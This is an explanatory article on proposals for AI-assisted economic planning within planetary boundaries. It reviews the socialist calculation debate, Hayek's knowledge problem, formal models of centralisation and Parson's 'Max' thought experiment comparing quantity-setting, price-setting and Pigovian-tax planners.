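# Using AI to plan an economy for prosperity within ecological limits

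## What is being proposed

Economic planning by artificial intelligence is the idea that a computer system could work out what a whole economy should produce, with which resources and for whom. In its ecological form, the system would aim to help people prosper while keeping total resource use and pollution at levels the Earth can sustain. The idea bears on the "calculation debate", in which economists have argued since 1920 over whether anyone can plan an economy rationally without market prices. It also draws on more recent attempts by scientists to estimate how far human activity can change the climate, the oceans and the living world before the risks mount.

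*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes the perspective of post-growth economics, a family of positions that puts wellbeing within ecological limits ahead of GDP growth in rich countries. Critics of planning have long held that an economy is too complicated to compute from the top down. The paper suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, might remove this obstacle.

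The proposal, in outline, is for advanced AI tools to identify what people need and which ways of meeting those needs use the fewest resources. The tools would then set out a range of policies, all consistent with social and environmental sustainability. Citizens would debate the options in public and choose by direct democracy. Universal public services would provide for people according to need, rather than markets providing for them according to what they can pay.

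People would stay in charge of government and use AI as a tool. O'Neill and colleagues want "tool AI", specialised systems that people use on particular problems, to take priority over "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf and which they fear could end in an irreversible loss of human control. This preference for specialised systems is in some tension with their argument for planning, which relies on a very general intelligence. They come closest to reconciling the two when they cite with approval the "scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system that explains the world but takes no action in it.

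The planning idea takes up about a paragraph near the end of an article mostly about the dangers of developing AI in an economy that prioritizes growth. The authors say it is too early to outline a full economics of AGI, and they offer no model of how the planning would work. Earlier, they argue that the world already has the technology to deal with climate change, but that vested interests, misinformation and economic structures stand in the way. If they are right, better calculation would not remove the main obstacle unless the new way of choosing policies also shifted power.

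Some related proposals do not depend on AGI. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) considers how digital product data and AI could support a democratic economy within planetary boundaries. It uses Marvin Minsky's broad definition of AI as machines doing things that would require intelligence if people did them. Ordinary planning software would meet that definition, so people could try parts of the idea now.

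### Three degrees of delegation

How much a planner may decide is separate from how capable it is. Suppose a country has to cut its use of nitrogen fertiliser. A planner that advises would show voters or ministers several ways of doing it, with the likely effect of each on harvests, incomes and rivers, and they would choose. A planner that sets or corrects prices would put a charge on fertiliser and adjust it over time, and each farmer would decide how much to buy. A planner that sets quantities would decide how many tonnes each farm gets. Edward Parson's thought experiment about a planner called Max centres on the choice between setting prices and setting quantities.

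O'Neill and colleagues' proposal counts as advice, even though their economy would provide many goods in set quantities, because citizens would choose those quantities after seeing the system's options. The degree of delegation depends on what the AI may decide, whatever mix of markets and public provision people adopt.

Advice can still carry considerable power. There are an enormous number of workable plans for an economy, but a voter can compare perhaps five, so whoever writes the rule for picking those five has decided much of the outcome before the vote.

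### What prices do, and what they leave out

In a market nobody decides how much fertiliser a country will use. A farmer buys another sack if the extra wheat will sell for more than the sack costs. A factory makes another if the price covers the gas, the wages and the machinery. When farmers want more than the factories make, the price rises, so some farmers buy less and the factories expand, without any of them needing to know the others' reasons.

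A plan allocates goods by instruction instead of by bids. A planning office asks factories what they can make and farms what they need, checks that the totals match, and issues orders. Matching the totals is hard because goods are used to make other goods. Making fertiliser takes gas, drilling gas wells takes steel, and steelworkers need bread, so changing one target means changing many others. Real economies use both methods. For example, a government that offers free schooling plans the number of school places and buys the desks on the market.

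O'Neill and colleagues object to markets on two main grounds. The first is that markets allocate goods by ability to pay, so grain can fuel one family's car while another lacks bread. The second is that markets respond to wants, which advertising shapes, rather than to needs.

Prices also often leave out ecological damage. When rain washes fertiliser off the field into a river, algae spread and fish die downstream. The fishing family bears the loss, not the farmer or the factory. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. The price of the sack covers gas, wages and machinery but not the dead fish, so farmers use more fertiliser than they would if they had to pay for the damage. Similarly, nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody charges for dumping carbon dioxide in it, and many of the people who will suffer the consequences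 are not yet born and can't influence today's prices.

Governments have two standard remedies, Pigovian taxes and resource caps. A Pigovian tax adds a charge to a transaction equal to the harm it does to others, so total pollution still depends on how buyers respond. A resource cap limits total use and lets the price adjust. O'Neill and colleagues recommend both, including for the energy that AI data centres use. They say caps guarantee that use stays under the limit, but this guarantee depends on how well the caps are enforced.

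Like a market, a plan can leave out ecological damage. For example, a planning office that measures its success only in tonnes of wheat doesn't count the fish killed by growing it.

### Scores, limits and shadow prices

Before a computer can solve such a problem, someone has to state it as a score and a set of limits. The objective function is the formula for the score, which the planner tries to make as high as possible. For a baker deciding what to make tomorrow, the score might be the day's takings. A constraint is a limit that any acceptable plan must respect, whatever its score. The baker's oven runs for ten hours a day, so a plan that needs eleven is unacceptable even if it would bring in more money.

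The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best attainable score would rise if the limit were loosened by one unit. If one more hour of oven time would let the baker take in another €12, an oven hour has a shadow price of €12. If she always ends the day with flour to spare, another kilo would earn her nothing, so the shadow price of flour is zero. If *V*(*b*) is the best score attainable under a limit *b*, the shadow price is *V*(*b* + 1) − *V*(*b*).

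A national limit on nitrogen also has a shadow price, even if no market trades the right to use nitrogen, because the calculation produces the price. The shadow price links the stronger degrees of delegation. A planner could charge every farmer that price and let them buy as much nitrogen as they like, or it could assign each farmer a tonnage. In a textbook economy with full information and well-behaved costs, both methods produce the same allocation.

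The shadow price of a limit measures what people give up by keeping to the limit, whereas a Pigovian tax measures the harm they do to others. The two are equal only if the limit is set where one more tonne of the limited substance would do exactly as much harm as good. Shadow prices also depend on the objective function. If the objective is to raise national income, an extra tonne of nitrogen is worth what the extra harvest sells for. If it is to reduce hunger, the value depends on who eats the harvest. Somebody therefore has to decide what the economy is for before a planner can calculate the right shadow prices.

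### Planetary boundaries and the Doughnut

In the ecological version of the proposal, the most important constraints come from Earth science. The planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, estimates a "safe operating space" for each of nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large, abrupt or irreversible change. The nine are climate change, the integrity of the biosphere, land use, fresh water, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, ocean acidification, "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals, aerosols in the air, and the ozone layer. According to the 2026 Planetary Health Check, humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

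Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that researchers track the nine planetary boundaries with 13 control variables, including the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the rate at which species die out. A factory manager could not work directly from either figure. The planner would have to turn a global concentration into a yearly allowance of emissions, then divide it among countries and industries, which is a question of fairness as much as of chemistry. Setting the boundaries also requires judgement, because they mark a zone where risk rises, and where to draw the line depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept.

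The economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut combines this ceiling with a social minimum, drawn as two rings. The inner ring is the social foundation, the minimum that people need in areas such as health, education and energy, and anyone below it is in shortfall. The outer ring is the ecological ceiling, made up of the planetary boundaries, and an economy beyond it is in overshoot. In the space between the rings, everyone has enough and the Earth system stays stable.

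O'Neill and colleagues suggest giving AI the task of "getting us into the Doughnut". They find it harder to imagine this going catastrophically wrong than an instruction to maximise GDP, because it requires the system to meet many thresholds together (they call this "satisficing") rather than push any single score to the extreme. To illustrate the framework, they invent a scenario in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion, and eases the pressure on land and nutrients but adds to climate change and water use. The Doughnut displays these changes side by side but does not specify how much better health would make up for worse equality. A planner choosing between two such futures would need that exchange rate or some other rule for deciding.

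### Three meanings of prosperity

"Prosperity" has at least three rival measures: income, needs met, and the wellbeing people report in surveys. The choice of measure could change where a planner sends the last shipload of nitrogen fertiliser that a cap allows. A planner maximising income would send it to whichever crop sells for most, perhaps cut flowers for export. One maximising needs met would send it to staple crops for households short of food. One maximising reported wellbeing might send it to allotments and parks, if surveys showed that people near them were more satisfied with their lives.

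Each measure has a known weakness. Income is the easiest to count, but a euro's worth of roses counts the same as a euro's worth of bread. To measure needs, somebody has to list them and decide how much is enough. Surveys let people speak for themselves, but those who have long lived with very little may have learned to say they are content.

Post-growth scholars hold that once people have met their needs, more income does little for their wellbeing, though other economists dispute this. If the claim is correct, the choice of measure matters most in rich countries and least in poor ones, where higher incomes can both meet needs and improve lives. O'Neill and colleagues add that people do not always want, or even recognise, the things most likely to improve their lives in the long run, and that advanced AI might understand human needs better than today's institutions do. This premise is awkward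 for a proposal that ends in direct democracy, because the people who misjudge their needs when they shop would also be voting. O'Neill and colleagues appear to expect public deliberation to bring out better judgement than advertising does.

### Forerunners

In *Designing the Future*, Jacque Fresco (2007) goes much further in handing decisions to machines. His "resource-based economy" has no money. It begins with a technical survey that compares what the world's population needs, such as housing, food, water and health care, with what the planet can supply while leaving room for other species. Sensors in fields and cities then send data to computers that manage production directly. Fresco compares this arrangement to the nervous system, which responds to an infected toe without deliberation, and he expects the human role in decisions to shrink.

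The analogy assumes that people share a goal. Measuring soil nutrients with a probe does not settle whether a district should get a clinic or a school. Fresco holds that such answers become readily available once the wellbeing of all replaces money as society's mission. He also relies on abundance from fusion, geothermal heat and the oceans to remove most conflicts over who gets what. A planner working within planetary boundaries cannot assume abundance, because its binding limits have shadow prices above zero and giving a tonne to one use means withholding it from another.

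Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, asked instead what superintelligent machines would do in a market economy with almost no political restraint. The thought experiment assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI follow its goals. Firms grow by reinvesting retained earnings, which are what remains after wages, payments to owners, depreciation and taxes. Competition favours the firms that retain most, so it pushes each of those deductions down. Wages fall to subsistence, or to zero if machines replace all workers. Payments to owners disappear too, because firms without owners to pay outcompete the rest. Firms come to use resources extremely efficiently, but they spend the savings on further growth (the "rebound effect"), and the damage to ecosystems continues. In the end, firms produce mainly what other firms need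 for investment.

The premises are extreme, and Pueyo calls the uncertainty vast. Pueyo still identifies a risk that careful programming alone would not remove, because in this scenario the goal of endless growth comes from competition rather than from a programmer. Pueyo proposes democratic control of markets, which need not mean a fully planned economy. One suggestion is to make demand for a firm's products rise with the wages it pays and fall with the resources it uses. This is close to correcting prices, although Pueyo doubts that adding a few minimum rules to ordinary competition would be enough.

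### What the evidence has to settle

Whether an AI planner could do what its advocates hope depends on five questions, which require different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the planner can get enough information, since much of what a farmer knows about her own fields, for example, has never been entered in a database. The second is whether it can compute a plan for millions of goods before the data go out of date. The third is whether any acceptable plan exists that meets everyone's needs within ecological limits. The fourth is whether anyone can specify the goal so that a plan that scores well also does what people intended. The fifth is who may delegate such decisions, on whose behalf, and with what power to take them back.

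## Economic theory: whether a planner can know enough

The dispute over what a planner can know began in Vienna just after the First World War. Governments had directed factories, railways and food supplies during the war, and the economist Otto Neurath concluded from this that a central office could also run a complex economy in peacetime. He expected money to become unnecessary, as Lynne Kiesling recounts in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. In 1919 he proposed planning "in kind". Planners would describe each possible plan as a list of physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal, hours of work and numbers of homes, and judge each list as a whole against people's needs. Planetary boundaries are also physical quantities, so an ecological planner would have to do at least some of its accounting in kind.

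### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Ludwig von Mises, another Viennese economist, disagreed. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he granted that people in a socialist state could still trade the consumer goods they received. If smokers regularly swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities can see how much people value cigars relative to cigarettes. But the state would own every mine, machine and factory, so nobody would buy or sell these "production goods" and they would have no prices.

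The missing prices matter whenever there is more than one way to make something. A factory can make ammonia, the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser, with hydrogen from natural gas or with hydrogen from water and electricity. The electric method saves gas but needs more power and different machinery. A list of quantities doesn't show which method uses less of what society values, because that depends on what people could otherwise have made with the gas, the power and the steel in the machinery. In a market, prices reflect what rival buyers would pay for each of these, so a manager can add up the cost of each method and compare them. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), which defends Mises, restates his argument that without private ownership of the means of production there is no market for them, without a market there are no prices that reflect scarcity,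 and without those prices nobody can work out which methods are worth their cost.

Mises's reasoning has a weak step, because steel would have a shadow price even if nobody sold it. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, opposes planning from the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, but still calls Mises's focus on a common unit of account a mistake. An algorithm doesn't need to convert everything into money to find which sets of goods a stock of resources will yield. Some advocates of computer planning would use hours of labour as the common unit, mainly to make the calculation easier. That would suit an ecological planner badly, since emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide takes no labour. The remaining part of Mises's objection concerns data, because shadow prices are only as good as the stocks, methods and priorities entered into the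 calculation.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought a planner could find the right prices by trial and error. In the model he published in 1936–37, consumers buy what they like and a Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs. Managers of state enterprises must use the cheapest method at those prices and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The Board raises the price of steel if it runs short and lowers the price if steel piles up. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, Lange saw two advantages over a real market. Incomes would be more equal because nobody would live off capital, and planners could invest for the longer term. Boettke and colleagues report that Robert Heilbroner, who studied economics in the 1930s, later recalled that Lange seemed to have won the argument. In a late essay, published in 1967,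 Lange argued that computers had made even trial and error old-fashioned. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes his claim that once the equations are put on a computer, "we shall obtain the solution in less than a second".

Friedrich Hayek had already argued that a planner's main difficulty was getting the necessary information, rather than solving the equations. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepted that anyone with all the relevant information would face a problem of pure logic, and would need something like shadow prices to solve it, but he argued that nobody has all of it. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A manager knows that a machine is idle, or that a neighbour has spare stock when a delivery fails. This knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" goes out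 of date quickly, and it is lost when statisticians combine different things into totals.

Hayek argued that prices let people use knowledge scattered across the economy without anyone having to pass it all on. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to find a way to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". He also doubted that the managers in Lange's scheme would follow its rules honestly. This objection is about incentives, so it would apply even if the planner knew a great deal.

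### Size, data, skill and discovery

Critics of AI planning cite Hayek's essay in support of at least four objections, often without distinguishing them. The first is that the computation is too large. The second is that nobody can collect the data. The third is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words or data. The fourth is that some knowledge may not exist until competition creates it.

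More capable AI helps most with the objection that the planning problem is too large to compute. The British economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1934 that planners could solve the equations on paper but that the method was "quite unworkable" in practice. His judgement depended on the machinery of the time, and how much of it still holds depends on solver speeds and the size of real planning problems. Mises argued in 1938, and Megger argues again, that people who act on today's prices change the situation, so the correct plan changes while the planner is still calculating it. Faster recalculation helps with this problem too. Most Austrian economists, however, no longer base their case on size. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that no advance in computing can replace the process of discovery in a competitive market.

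The objection about data has also weakened. Hayek assumed that a central authority would work from statistics, which have to ignore small differences of place and quality. A modern database can instead record the position and free space of each lorry. Using Hayek's own examples, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) observe in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that a large retailer's head office can now see half-empty lorries and surplus stock better than a local shopkeeper can.

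The remaining problem is partly one of privacy and honesty. Martinelli imagines Sarah, who needs a car and whose uncle, the local mechanic, would give her a discount. A planner looking for the most efficient allocation would have to know about the uncle. An AI system that read Sarah's messages could easily find out, but she might reasonably object. People may also hide facts or exaggerate their needs when an allocation depends on what they report. Boettke and Candela point out that Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, whose 1993 book inspired much of the recent interest in computer planning, accepted that a plan needs incentives for people to supply accurate information.

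Martinelli also sets planners a very high standard. In a town of 1,000 people, they must provide each person with exactly the car, or other good, that the person would have chosen in a free market. O'Neill and colleagues don't promise this. In their economy, planners would have to make sure that everyone can get to work, perhaps by bus, within a limit on emissions, which takes far less information.

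AI systems don't need people to explain their tacit knowledge if they can learn it from people's behaviour, which weakens what looks like a stronger argument for the critics. For example, an experienced kiln operator may see from the flame that a batch is going wrong without being able to explain how, but an AI system might learn from what the operator does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that learn workers' rules of thumb from transcripts of their conversations and recordings of where they look. Megger gives "soup" as an example of a word people use well but cannot define. It is an odd choice, because language models also learned to use the word well from examples rather than a definition.

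Megger's deeper argument, which draws on the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, is that human judgement involves understanding, and understanding doesn't follow an algorithm. Even if this is true, planning may not need understanding. A supermarket can forecast how much bread a town will buy on Saturday without understanding what bread means to anyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention more practical limits. Systems trained on past data do badly in rare situations and with unusual tastes, and people are still better at some manual work and at reading faces. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink.

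### When headquarters knows what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the argument into a formal model, which makes its assumptions easier to see. In the model, a headquarters and two local managers run a business, such as a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what people in her neighbourhood like to eat. Her effort depends on who owns the café, because ownership affects what she would keep if she fell out with headquarters.

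Two numbers matter. The first, λ, measures coordination: an extra unit of a manager's effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could realise alone. If knowledge can move freely to headquarters, central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.5, for example, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5. If the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership produces more instead, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in algebra. In the model, AI makes such knowledge transferable.

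Headquarters must also be able to handle what it receives. For *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to exceed about 7.6 if headquarters can keep track of only 20 of them, but only about 1.5 if AI lets it keep track of all 100. So AI favours the centre in two ways, by moving knowledge there and by letting the centre use it.

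Going from a café chain to a whole country is a large step. A café chain buys its coffee and rents its premises at market prices, and it goes bankrupt if it gets too much wrong. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to check its decisions against. Goldfarb has doubts about this step in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper. He also points out that headquarters holds much tacit knowledge, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. AI could give that knowledge to the café owner, who might then manage without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. An economy replacing its energy, farming and building methods within a few decades is in such a period.

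A planner could also deplete the knowledge it depends on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who add a little to shared knowledge when they learn about their own circumstances. When an AI system tells them what to do, they make less effort to learn, and shared knowledge stops growing. It could even dwindle over time, a possibility that the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) lists among the main findings. For example, a farmer who follows the planner's fertiliser advice may stop running her own trials, leaving the planner with nothing new to learn from her. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. Both results are theoretical, but they suggest that one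 planner for everything would know less than many planners for particular places and subjects.

Daron Acemoglu, who worked on both models, does not believe that AI overcomes the case against central planning. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, he called the idea an interesting thought experiment that offers "only a superficial critique of Hayek". He argued that even a planner that could gather and process all information would concentrate power, and that a lack of information was not why Stalin starved Ukraine. His own challenge to Hayek is that if most people get their information from the models of a few large companies, markets may no longer keep knowledge dispersed, and governments may have to regulate to protect the decentralisation that Hayek valued.

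### Knowledge that competition creates

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has predicted that big data will let planners find the market's "invisible hand" and "finally achieve a planned economy". Boettke and Candela, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), reply that the information planners need doesn't exist in advance. A firm doesn't know what a new product will cost until it has tried to make it, and customers don't know whether they will buy it until they see it priced alongside the alternatives. On this view, the data Ma wants to collect arise only through competition, so a planner that ended competition would no longer have them.

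*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, applies this idea to today's AI models. These models are trained on records that market economies produced, so their information about value comes from markets. The preprint argues that such models may be good at choosing the best of the known possibilities, but that adding new ones is the role of entrepreneurs. A planner would lack information about what people would have paid to use the same resources differently, because only competitive bidding reveals it. The preprint's data do little to support this part of the argument. The data cover 127 AI companies and help explain which of them survived, but all 127 operated in a market, so the data cannot show how a planner would have done. A planned economy could also keep a market in consumer goods, as both Mises and Lange assumed it would, and would then lose only the bidding for producer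 goods such as machines and materials.

Kiesling makes a related distinction in Knowledge Problem between computation, which processes data, and economic calculation, which means judging what one use of a resource is worth compared with another. That judgement depends on human preferences, and an AI system has none of its own about whether steel goes into a bridge or a tram. This is correct, but O'Neill and colleagues want citizens to choose the goals. Kiesling's point is an objection to their proposal only if citizens cannot express their preferences in enough detail, and a vote on five plans leaves out most of the preferences people reveal when they shop.

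Martinelli argues that planning is impossible in principle, whatever the technology. He ranks agents by what they can do. A thermostat acts on its surroundings, a more capable system works out how to reach a given goal, and a "proactive" agent comes up with new goals. Entrepreneurs are proactive, and he holds that neither AI nor public bodies can replace them. His claim about AI concerns what engineers can build, so it cannot show that planning is impossible in principle. But it does leave advocates of planning with a dilemma, because an AI planner that could replace entrepreneurs by inventing its own goals would be the kind of "agentic AI" that O'Neill and colleagues want to avoid.

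Martinelli also limits the discovery argument to a single central body that replaces the market altogether, leaving aside price regulation and decentralised planning. Geoffrey Hodgson, whose work Boettke and colleagues discuss, accepts what Mises and Hayek wrote about planning but still wants the state to intervene against inequality and environmental damage. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, argue that Austrians draw too strong a conclusion from their philosophy of the market, and that technical progress affects whether planning is feasible.

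### A test case: low-carbon cement

Suppose someone proposes a new cement that replaces much of the usual limestone with clay. Making ordinary cement releases carbon dioxide, partly because limestone gives off the gas when heated. How much could a planner find out about the new cement without a market?

An AI planner with a laboratory could work out most of the chemistry of a new cement. It could test thousands of mixtures for strength, setting time and emissions, probably faster than rival firms that keep their results secret from each other. Hayek himself accepted that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. The planner could then build a pilot plant and measure how much fuel and labour it uses. It could also supply the cement to a random half of the country's building sites and compare the results, which no private firm could do. From this trial it would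 learn, for example, that some builders find the cement sets too slowly in winter.

Neither a planner nor a market could learn quickly whether concrete will last for sixty years, so this difficulty is not an argument for either one.

The planner would have more trouble finding out how much a slow-setting cement inconveniences its users. If it asks builders how much they mind waiting an extra day, those who pay nothing for speed will say that speed is essential. To get a more honest answer, it could give each builder a budget and let them choose between fast cement and, say, better windows. That would work, but it would require the planner to run a market in building materials.

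The planner also could not know the value of uses that nobody has thought of. Its shadow prices for clay, kilns and engineers cover only the alternatives in its model. If the best replacement for cement turned out to be a new way of building in timber, the model would not show how much the cement project was holding that method back until somebody had proposed it.

Competition helps here because people disagree. An inventor turned down by nineteen investors can still persuade the twentieth, whereas a sole planner's refusal is final. A planner could partly copy this by reserving money for ideas it rates poorly, or by dividing the budget among several systems trained to judge differently. It would also need a rule for closing failed projects, which in a market close when their investors' money runs out. The discovery argument is therefore strong against a planner that has a monopoly on trying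 things, but much weaker against one that runs its own experiments and lets others run theirs.

However, competition leads investors to look for what is profitable, so in a market with no charge on carbon, the twenty investors have little reason to consider low-carbon cement.

### Damage that nobody pays for

In *The Problem of Knowledge in the Anthropocene*, Durand (2025) builds this into a general objection to Hayek. Markets correct mistakes through losses. A firm that wastes steel earns less than its rivals and has to change or close. This works only if the loss falls on whoever made the mistake, and soon enough to matter. Ecological damage often falls on other people, in other places, decades later. Hayek saw part of this problem in 1944, when he accepted that the authorities have to regulate directly where the harm from using a property spreads beyond its owner.

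Durand adds that learning from mistakes is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. He cites Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who warned in 2004 that the effects of losing natural capital may stay small for a long time and then become immense once a threshold is crossed. Trial and error works well for finding out which cement sells, but an ice sheet's collapse is too dangerous to learn about that way.

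By 1960 Hayek was treating natural resources much like any other capital, which an owner may use up if something better comes of it. He admitted that this rests on "an act of faith" that people will have found a substitute by the time a resource runs out. Industry would have developed far more slowly, he wrote, if governments had listened to nineteenth-century warnings that coal was running out. Durand replies that the climate would probably be more stable today. The example is awkward for both sides, because the experts of the time worried about scarcity and missed the larger danger of climate change, which the price of coal did not reflect either.

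Austrian economists have two answers. One is that prices leave out the dead fish because nobody owns the river. If the fishing family owned its stretch of water, it could sue the farmer or charge for the damage, and the price of wheat would then include that cost. This can work where polluters are few and it is clear who harmed whom. It is hard to see how it could work for the atmosphere, where billions of people emit carbon dioxide.

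Their better answer is that the planner doesn't know what the damage is worth either. Nobody bids for a stable climate, so an official or an AI system that sets a Pigovian tax has to estimate the harm, and may get it badly wrong. A cap avoids some of this difficulty. To cap nitrogen in a river, the planner has to estimate how much the river can take before the fish die, but not what the fish are worth. That estimate is scientific knowledge of the kind Hayek was willing to leave to experts. People still have to decide how much risk to accept, but a market wouldn't have made that decision for them either.

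Hayek granted that governments probably know some things about the future that the owners of resources do not. He thought governments should share that knowledge, since spreading expert knowledge is easier than gathering local knowledge. The philosopher John O'Neill, whom Durand follows here, doubts that it is easier, because experts, too, rely on tacit skills that take years to learn, and no shopper could keep up with the research on every product they buy.

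Recent experience with green finance partly supports O'Neill. Much of it works by telling investors which companies and projects are sustainable and leaving them to act on the information. Durand cites a 2024 study of American green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. It found that only about 2% of the money companies and cities raised went to start projects with clearly new green features. Most of the rest refinanced old debt or continued existing work. The 2% figure measures only novelty, and refinancing a wind farm can still be useful. But the finding suggests that information alone does little when the green option earns no more than the alternative.

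Hayek's tin example offers a better way to spread what the experts know. Once a government has capped emissions and the right to emit has a price, a builder choosing between two cements doesn't need to understand the climate, just as a user of tin doesn't need to know why tin is scarce. The price reflects the scarcity that the cap created. People can then act on their local knowledge, as Hayek wanted, within a limit that no market would have set.

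Durand's own plan also leaves to local people anything that can be handled locally. He wants society to decide on major investments politically, and a central body to deal with problems that appear only at national scale. He does not expect better data to change this, because he thinks the natural world will always be more complicated than any plan for it, and he takes from Neurath a warning against "the illusion of complete knowledge". For that reason he wants planners to preserve natural cycles rather than try to manage them.

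## A thought experiment: setting quantities, setting prices or correcting prices

Hayek and Lange disagreed partly about what future machines could compute, which neither could know. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, avoids this question in *Max* (2020) by imagining an AI system, also called Max, that has unlimited computing power and can optimise any well-specified goal. He then asks what could still go wrong. He does not assume that Max has all the data it needs, because data can be expensive or intrusive to collect and people may not supply it honestly.

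Parson keeps the rest of the economy fairly familiar. People still choose what to consume, partly because he values that freedom and partly because Max learns what they want from their choices. Goods are still scarce, so people have limited budgets and consumer goods have prices. People still work, though far fewer than today. Firms still exist, under human or AI managers, and Max acts only on their dealings with each other and with customers. The assumption of scarcity distinguishes this economy from Fresco's moneyless one and makes the thought experiment more useful for thinking about ecological limits.

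### Quantity Max

In the first design, Max works like an old-fashioned planning office. It might send a fertiliser plant set amounts of gas, machinery and labour, and tell the manager how many tonnes to deliver, where and when. With unlimited computing power, the totals match across the whole economy, apart from disruptions such as snowstorms and breakdowns.

The trouble starts inside the plant, where the manager knows things that Max doesn't, such as how much gas the plant needs. She could sell some of the gas on the side, ship weaker fertiliser, mistreat her staff or let waste run into the river, as long as she can hide it. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but knows more and wants something different. Faster computing doesn't solve it, because the problem isn't in Max's calculations. Max could give the manager more detailed orders, but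 then she couldn't use her judgement, which is the reason for having a manager. Parson rejects Quantity Max mainly because of the agency problem, though he also objects on grounds of liberty.

His argument depends partly on how Max pays managers. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a firm with a production target has just as much reason to keep costs down as one that faces a price, provided it bears some of its own costs. Max could therefore let the manager keep part of whatever she saves. But this would also reward her for making weaker fertiliser, and the farms Max had assigned to her plant could not buy from anyone else.

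### Price Max

Price Max sets the price of everything that firms buy and sell, and lets managers decide what to do at those prices. A manager who wastes gas now loses money, and one who ships poor fertiliser loses customers. Lange's planning board also set prices, but it left those of consumer goods, and wages, to the market. Price Max sets these too. Parson adds that firms must keep enough of their profits to make good management worthwhile. Lange's plan taxed away the whole surplus, and drew some of its strongest criticism for doing so.

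To find the right prices, Max has to reconstruct what a market would reveal: how much there is of each resource, what else people could do with it, which production methods are available and what consumers want. Parson thinks sensors, company accounts and machine records may already supply enough data about production, since large companies use such data to run their supply chains. He is less sure that Max could get enough tacit knowledge and other information that people have to report. He assumes better sensors, rewards for honest disclosure and penalties for lying can keep this manageable, but admits that others could dispute this.

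Purchase records may be enough to predict what consumers will buy, but they don't show whether a purchase made someone's life better. A planner that aims at wellbeing therefore also needs other data.

Even if Max had all these data, most of its prices would be close to ordinary market prices. Parson compares this to the Borges character who independently writes *Don Quixote* again. Max would also have to suppress black markets, because buyers and sellers would sometimes prefer to trade at a different price.

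### Pigovian Max

Parson's preferred design starts with the market price. A buyer and seller agree on a price, and Max adds a tax if the transaction harms other people or a subsidy if it benefits them. The buyer and seller see the adjustment before they commit. Max might tax coal and subsidise vaccination.

Pigovian Max doesn't need to calculate what gas is worth to a fertiliser plant, because the plant's bid already reflects that. It does need data about effects outside the transaction, such as how much nitrogen reaches the river and how much people mind when fish die. Economists now estimate such values from surveys and people's behaviour. Parson calls these methods "quite crude" but is confident that Max could at least match them. He also suggests that relatively few goods, including fossil fuels, toxic chemicals and fertiliser, may account for most of the external effects, in which case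 Max could leave most prices alone.

HumanProgress, a pro-market website, objects that Max and similar proposals overlook how property, prices and profit generate information and guide innovation. This criticism applies more to Price Max than to Pigovian Max, which keeps all three. Max doesn't decide which products go on sale in either design, so inventors can still try ideas that its calculations left out. But Parson also wants Max to take away "rents", meaning the extra profits that firms make from market power. He accepts that people disagree about where rents end and a fair return on a risky investment begins. If Max classified a fair return as rent, it could tax away the reward for developing a new low-carbon cement.

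### Problems with the first price

Buyers and sellers who know that Max will adjust their price may bargain less carefully or try to manipulate the adjustment. If Max adds a carbon charge, which depends on emissions whatever the agreed price, they would gain by under-reporting emissions. If Max is correcting for excessive profit, they could report a low price and pay the rest privately.

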